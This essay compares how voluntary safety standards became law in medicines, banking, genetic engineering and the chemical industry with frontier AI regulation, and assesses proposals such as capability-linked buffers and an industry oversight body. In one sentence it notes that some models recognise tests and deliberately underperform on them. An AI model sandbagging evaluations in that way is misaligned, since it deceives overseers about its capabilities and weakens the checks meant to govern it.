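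## What the two histories predict for frontier AI

People who work on AI policy already look to older industries for guidance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, recommends "rigorous analysis of historical cases" to predict outcomes in new domains, and draws cases from consumer products, energy and the internet. Pablo Hernández de Cos, while he chaired the Basel Committee, urged world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI, according to Retail Banker International. *Scaling and Sustaining Standards*, a case study of the Basel accords, was written mainly for people who design standards for AI and biosecurity.

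The argument from medicines and banking to AI has two premises:

- In both older cases, the same few conditions decided when a voluntary standard became law. An authority had the legal power to enforce it or could soon get that power, a finished text was available, someone had a strong reason to act, and leading countries could put pressure on others through access to their markets.
- Frontier AI meets these conditions.

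If frontier AI follows both histories, voluntary commitments should become law in a few leading jurisdictions, spread because companies elsewhere want access to those markets, and weaken as people forget the danger that prompted them.

The histories of medicines and banking aren't enough to test the first premise, because both fields are known for voluntary standards that became binding. It helps to add American rules on genetic engineering, which became binding only in part, and the chemical industry's safety programme, which stayed private.

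### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might accidentally make a harmless microbe infectious. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), a panel of experts then called for a pause in certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, turned their report into guidelines.

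The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the work they paid for, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Four congressional committees held hearings in 1977. Some bills would have licensed laboratories, and one would have stopped the research altogether until someone had assessed the risk. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980, a much milder bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of such work also failed. Several states and local governments passed their own rules.

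That sequence of scientists' warnings, voluntary rules, state laws and stalled federal bills closely resembles the American history of frontier AI so far. In genetics, the federal bills failed as many scientists came to believe their warnings had exaggerated the danger. NIH loosened its guidelines repeatedly. In April 1981 its advisory committee discussed a proposal by two scientists to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties, and that July NIH exempted most work with the laboratory bacterium used in about 80% of studies. But in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

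British ministers used a general 1974 law on health and safety at work to require anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify the authorities from 1 August 1978 (Hansard, 1978). That was about two years after NIH issued its guidelines. British officials later proposed requiring scientists to seek permission for experiments, according to The Scientist's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*.

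Britain and the United States faced the same science at the same time, and Britain, which had a suitable legal power, made a duty binding on everyone. This supports the first premise, although the British duty was at first only to notify. The American experience adds another condition, that people must continue to believe in the danger. This condition is easy to miss in medicines and banking, where unsafe drugs and failing banks sustained that belief.

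NIH extended its reach without a new statute. A notice from NIH (2002) reminded institutions that if they received any NIH support for such research, their privately funded projects had to follow the guidelines too. Frontier AI developers depend mainly on private investors and customers, so research grants would give a government less influence over them.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American opinion of the whole chemical industry fell during the 1980s. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to join. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution.

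Responsible Care resembled today's frontier safety frameworks in important ways. It listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the code.

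King and Lenox compared members' emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those of other chemical companies. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some comparisons they improved more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. Because emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, the programme would have looked successful to anyone who studied only its members.

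In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise this method because few plants changed their membership status and the production data were unreliable. They tried to correct for the kinds of firm that chose to join, and still found no reduction in pollution.

The results for accidents were better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a figure of 0.66 accidents. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion destroys their own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people, as would much of the harm from a dangerous AI model.

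Responsible Care also protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry set up the programme.

Responsible Care, the industry's best-known programme, stayed private, but Bhopal did lead to binding rules. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *What is EPCRA?*, Congress passed a law in 1986 on emergency planning and the public's right to know about toxic chemicals. Rules on preventing accidents took longer. Congress ordered them in 1990, and regulators issued one for workers' safety in February 1992 and another for the surrounding public in June 1996. The 1996 rule "built upon existing industry codes and standards", according to *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions Overview*, so some industry practice did become binding.

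King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's association, which inspected its members' power stations. The association twice gave its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who can investigate a company.

### Where frontier AI differs

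The second premise, that AI meets the same conditions, faces at least five objections.

AI frameworks can become binding even though companies wrote them, unlike the Basel accords, which supervisors wrote. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that AI laboratories also define the risks and choose the tests. Still, the chemical rule of 1996 shows that a regulator can build on industry standards without adopting an industry's whole programme, and the experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice did something similar. Company authorship does limit what a law can require if, as in California, the state enforces the company's own text.

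Few AI regulators have a power like drug approval. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to restrict or recall models in August. In April, before either change, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* had argued that no institution could compel a frontier developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements to test models from five leading developers before release, as CSIS notes, but those are voluntary.

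These powers are more like a bank supervisor's than a drug regulator's, because a model stays on the market unless officials act, while a new medicine needs their approval first. Banking is therefore the better guide to AI, and American bank regulators have gone almost nine years without applying a standard, although they had the power to apply it and a text to work from.

AI safety has no agreed measure comparable to the capital ratio. Laws use training compute to decide which developers to regulate, but compute does not show whether a model is safe. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that auditors can check a bank's balance sheet but have no similar way to check a model's capabilities. Some models can also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

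Good Clinical Practice became law without a number like the bank capital ratio, because inspectors could check procedures and records. So the lack of such a number is a smaller obstacle to passing a law than to spreading it. Investors and foreign supervisors could compare banks by their capital ratios, but would find it much harder to tell that a developer had tested a model carelessly.

Another objection is that models change faster than rules. The genetics guidelines offer some support for this, since NIH had concluded by 1978 that its original text was "unnecessarily restrictive". If Congress had enacted that text two years earlier, scientists might have had to wait for Congress to change it. NIH wrote a revision procedure into the guidelines and republished them in full three times by mid-1981. Schuett and colleagues recommend moving gradually from broad duties to specific rules, which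 would address much of the problem if a capable regulator controlled the revisions. If companies controlled them, they could use the revisions to drop their commitments quickly.

Finally, only a handful of firms in a few countries build frontier models, which could make agreement easier. King and Lenox list the small number of companies among the reasons the nuclear programme worked, and in 1987 two governments were enough to start the movement towards a world capital standard. But one government can also delay everyone, as the United States has with the latest Basel package. Officials in many places also hear from the same few experts and companies, and CSIS notes that the Global South had no say in the frameworks it compared. Most countries that later adopted the ICH guidelines did not help draft the early ones either.

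The second premise is therefore only partly true. Finished texts exist, companies worry about less cautious rivals, and the EU has a large market and the legal power to restrict access to it. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no authority required to examine each model and reach a decision.

### Is AI faster?

Comparing AI with the older cases requires choosing a starting date. The table counts months from 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its framework.

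| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed or signed | 9 | 24 | 27 |
| Developers must comply | 22 | 27 | 39 |
| First known formal use of enforcement powers | 35 | None after 38 | Not yet in force |

In Europe, voluntary AI commitments became rules that companies had to follow faster than any of the earlier standards did. Basel II, the quickest of those, took two and a half years, and Good Clinical Practice took eight. If we count only to the date of the first law, California took 24 months, longer than Japan's health ministry took with Good Clinical Practice (ten months) or the Federal Reserve with the first Basel accord (six months). Both of those authorities could write the rules themselves. Britain took about as long as California to pass its notification duty for genetic engineering.

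The European figures make AI's move from voluntary commitments to binding rules look slightly faster than it was. The EU was working on its AI Act before Anthropic published its safety framework, and hurriedly added generative models in 2023, so the Act was not based on the companies' frameworks. If we count instead from the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the closest thing to a shared text, California signed its law after 16 months and applied it after 19.

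The content of the rules matters more than either starting date. In January 1989 the Federal Reserve set a minimum capital ratio that banks could not change. In AI, duties to publish and report have quickly become binding, but more than three years after Anthropic's framework appeared, no American law sets a limit on dangerous capabilities that a developer can't rewrite.

Even the duties that took effect quickly seem slow compared with the pace of AI development. Mehta puts AI's capability cycles at weeks to quarters and bank credit cycles at years. If developers release a new generation of models every six months, California's law took more than four generations to come into force.

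The United States moved most quickly from pledges to a binding rule in late 2023. About three months after the White House pledges, an executive order from President Biden imposed reporting requirements on models more advanced than any that then existed. The Trump administration revoked the order in 2025.

### Predictions that events could refute

There are too few cases to justify numerical probabilities, but they do support some conditional predictions.

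Unless an AI system first causes a disaster that voters notice, Congress will probably make developers publish and report information before it lets an agency block a release. Disclosure also came first after Bhopal, and British rules on genetic engineering began with notification. The first Basel accord went straight to a limit, but supervisors had a measure they could write into it. The reported Senate plan includes a power to block releases, so this prediction could soon prove wrong if Congress passes that power without such a disaster.

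Industry could also trigger binding rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many industries got rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents, but that aviation leaders championed the American safety law of 1926 because they thought it necessary for commercial growth. Standards later rose sharply after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. AI companies might want a law for similar reasons, especially if the Commerce Department keeps acting without warning. Such a law would probably require little beyond what its supporters already do. This prediction would be wrong if leading developers backed minimum standards that forced most of them to change their practices.

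Governments will probably wait for one another to impose rules when their own companies would bear the cost. The EU postponed Basel's trading-book rules to protect European banks. Most of the developers affected by its AI law are American, so it has less reason to delay that law, though it may hesitate to use its strongest powers for fear of a dispute with Washington. If the EU ordered the withdrawal of a major American model while the United States had no comparable rule, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

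Agencies that already have the power to write rules will probably act before legislatures that must pass new laws. New York's new office for frontier AI is therefore likely to set minimum content for safety frameworks before California's legislature does. If California acts first, or the New York office never uses its power, existing legal authority matters less for AI than it did for Good Clinical Practice.

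When competition intensifies, companies will weaken their private promises sooner than governments weaken the law. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause when version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. Legislatures usually take longer than that to amend a law. This prediction would be wrong if leading developers restored unconditional promises while rivals were releasing stronger models with fewer safeguards.

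Laws may loosen too if nothing terrible happens. NIH relaxed its guidelines as fear of the research faded, and American regulators now propose to cut bank capital requirements they raised after 2008. If AI causes no serious harm for five years and the limits on it then become stricter, that would count against this pattern. The pattern doesn't show whether loosening is wise. Loosening the rules was probably sensible in genetics, where experience had changed scientists' view of the risk, but a quiet period in banking can just mean losses have not yet appeared.

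AI companies will probably have more influence over who checks them than over any other part of the rules. Legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from the Californian and New York bills, and large banks won the right to use their own risk models under Basel II. Future laws are therefore likely to let developers choose and pay their evaluators. The prediction would be wrong if a major jurisdiction appointed the evaluators itself over the companies' objections. Even if the prediction proves right, that alone would not show that the industry had captured its regulators.

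### Borrowing Basel's design

Some proposals would apply tools from bank regulation to AI without waiting for AI rules to develop as bank rules did. Basel III includes a capital buffer that supervisors can raise when lending is growing unusually fast and lower in a downturn. Mehta proposes something similar for models that companies use internally. When AI capabilities were advancing quickly, developers would have to isolate these models more strictly, limit their access to tools, deploy them more slowly or undergo more independent audits. The requirements would ease when progress slowed.

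The size of the buffer would depend partly on how much damage a misbehaving model could do, which Mehta estimates as:

exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and scores it 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach. Its exposure is 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer confines the model to a sealed test environment and its reach falls to 0.01, its exposure falls to 8 × 10²³, one-fiftieth of the original figure. Mehta would set a minimum score for reach, because a sealed model can quickly spread if someone connects it to other systems.

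A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours with full access to the model's internals count in full, but those with only the public interface count for a fifth. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under attack. A low score on either measure would increase the buffer.

The exposure formula scores autonomy relative to the current leader, so it misses gains in the leader's own autonomy. If this year's most autonomous model can work alone for a day and next year's for a week, both score 1, and exposure rises only if compute or reach does. Mehta's index of how fast the industry is advancing also includes dangerous-capability tests and benchmark results, which should reflect some of these gains, but a fixed scale of autonomy would measure them more directly.

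Easing requirements when progress slows is also risky. A dangerous model remains dangerous after its developer stops improving it, whereas a borrower eventually repays a loan. Mehta argues that easing rules in quiet periods makes them more likely to survive politically. The genetics guidelines support this, since NIH was still enforcing them in 2002, two decades after loosening them. It would be safer to relax the requirements for new models but keep those for existing models until tests show they are unnecessary.

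Banks chose favourable assumptions for their own risk models, and the Basel Committee responded with the output floor. To guard against similar gaming by AI developers, Mehta would give evaluators a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach, and make developers publish both their own score and the standard one. This is a good idea, and a government could adopt it without the rest of Mehta's system.

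Some parts of banking have no equivalent in frontier AI. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody can reverse the spread of a harmful model in the same way. The measures are also untested, and Mehta accepts that they could give false assurance. A voluntary trial would be worthwhile, but it is too early to write the formula into law.

A different proposal copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision. Lawfare reports that Google proposed this structure in June 2026, that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded version in July, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one.

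Such a body could hire experts faster than a government department and would know the industry well. Responsible Care shows how it could fail. The chemical association made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Auditors may achieve little if a bad report has no consequences. An AI version should have to report its findings to a federal agency that can restrict a model, just as the nuclear association could report its findings to its regulator.

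GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests creating an international organisation to certify whether each jurisdiction meets common standards, modelled on the bodies for aviation and shipping. Basel's peer assessments led Switzerland and Brazil to change their rules, but not the EU, which suggests that certification alone would work better on small countries than on large ones. Certification would have more force if large markets refused models from uncertified jurisdictions, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries might refuse their companies' models.

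All these designs give somebody more power over AI developers, and Mehta warns that a government could misuse that power to collect secrets or punish companies it dislikes. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic makes the concern concrete, whatever the department's motives were. Mehta proposes legal limits on how officials use the information they collect, court review, and an expiry date for the system unless legislators renew it.
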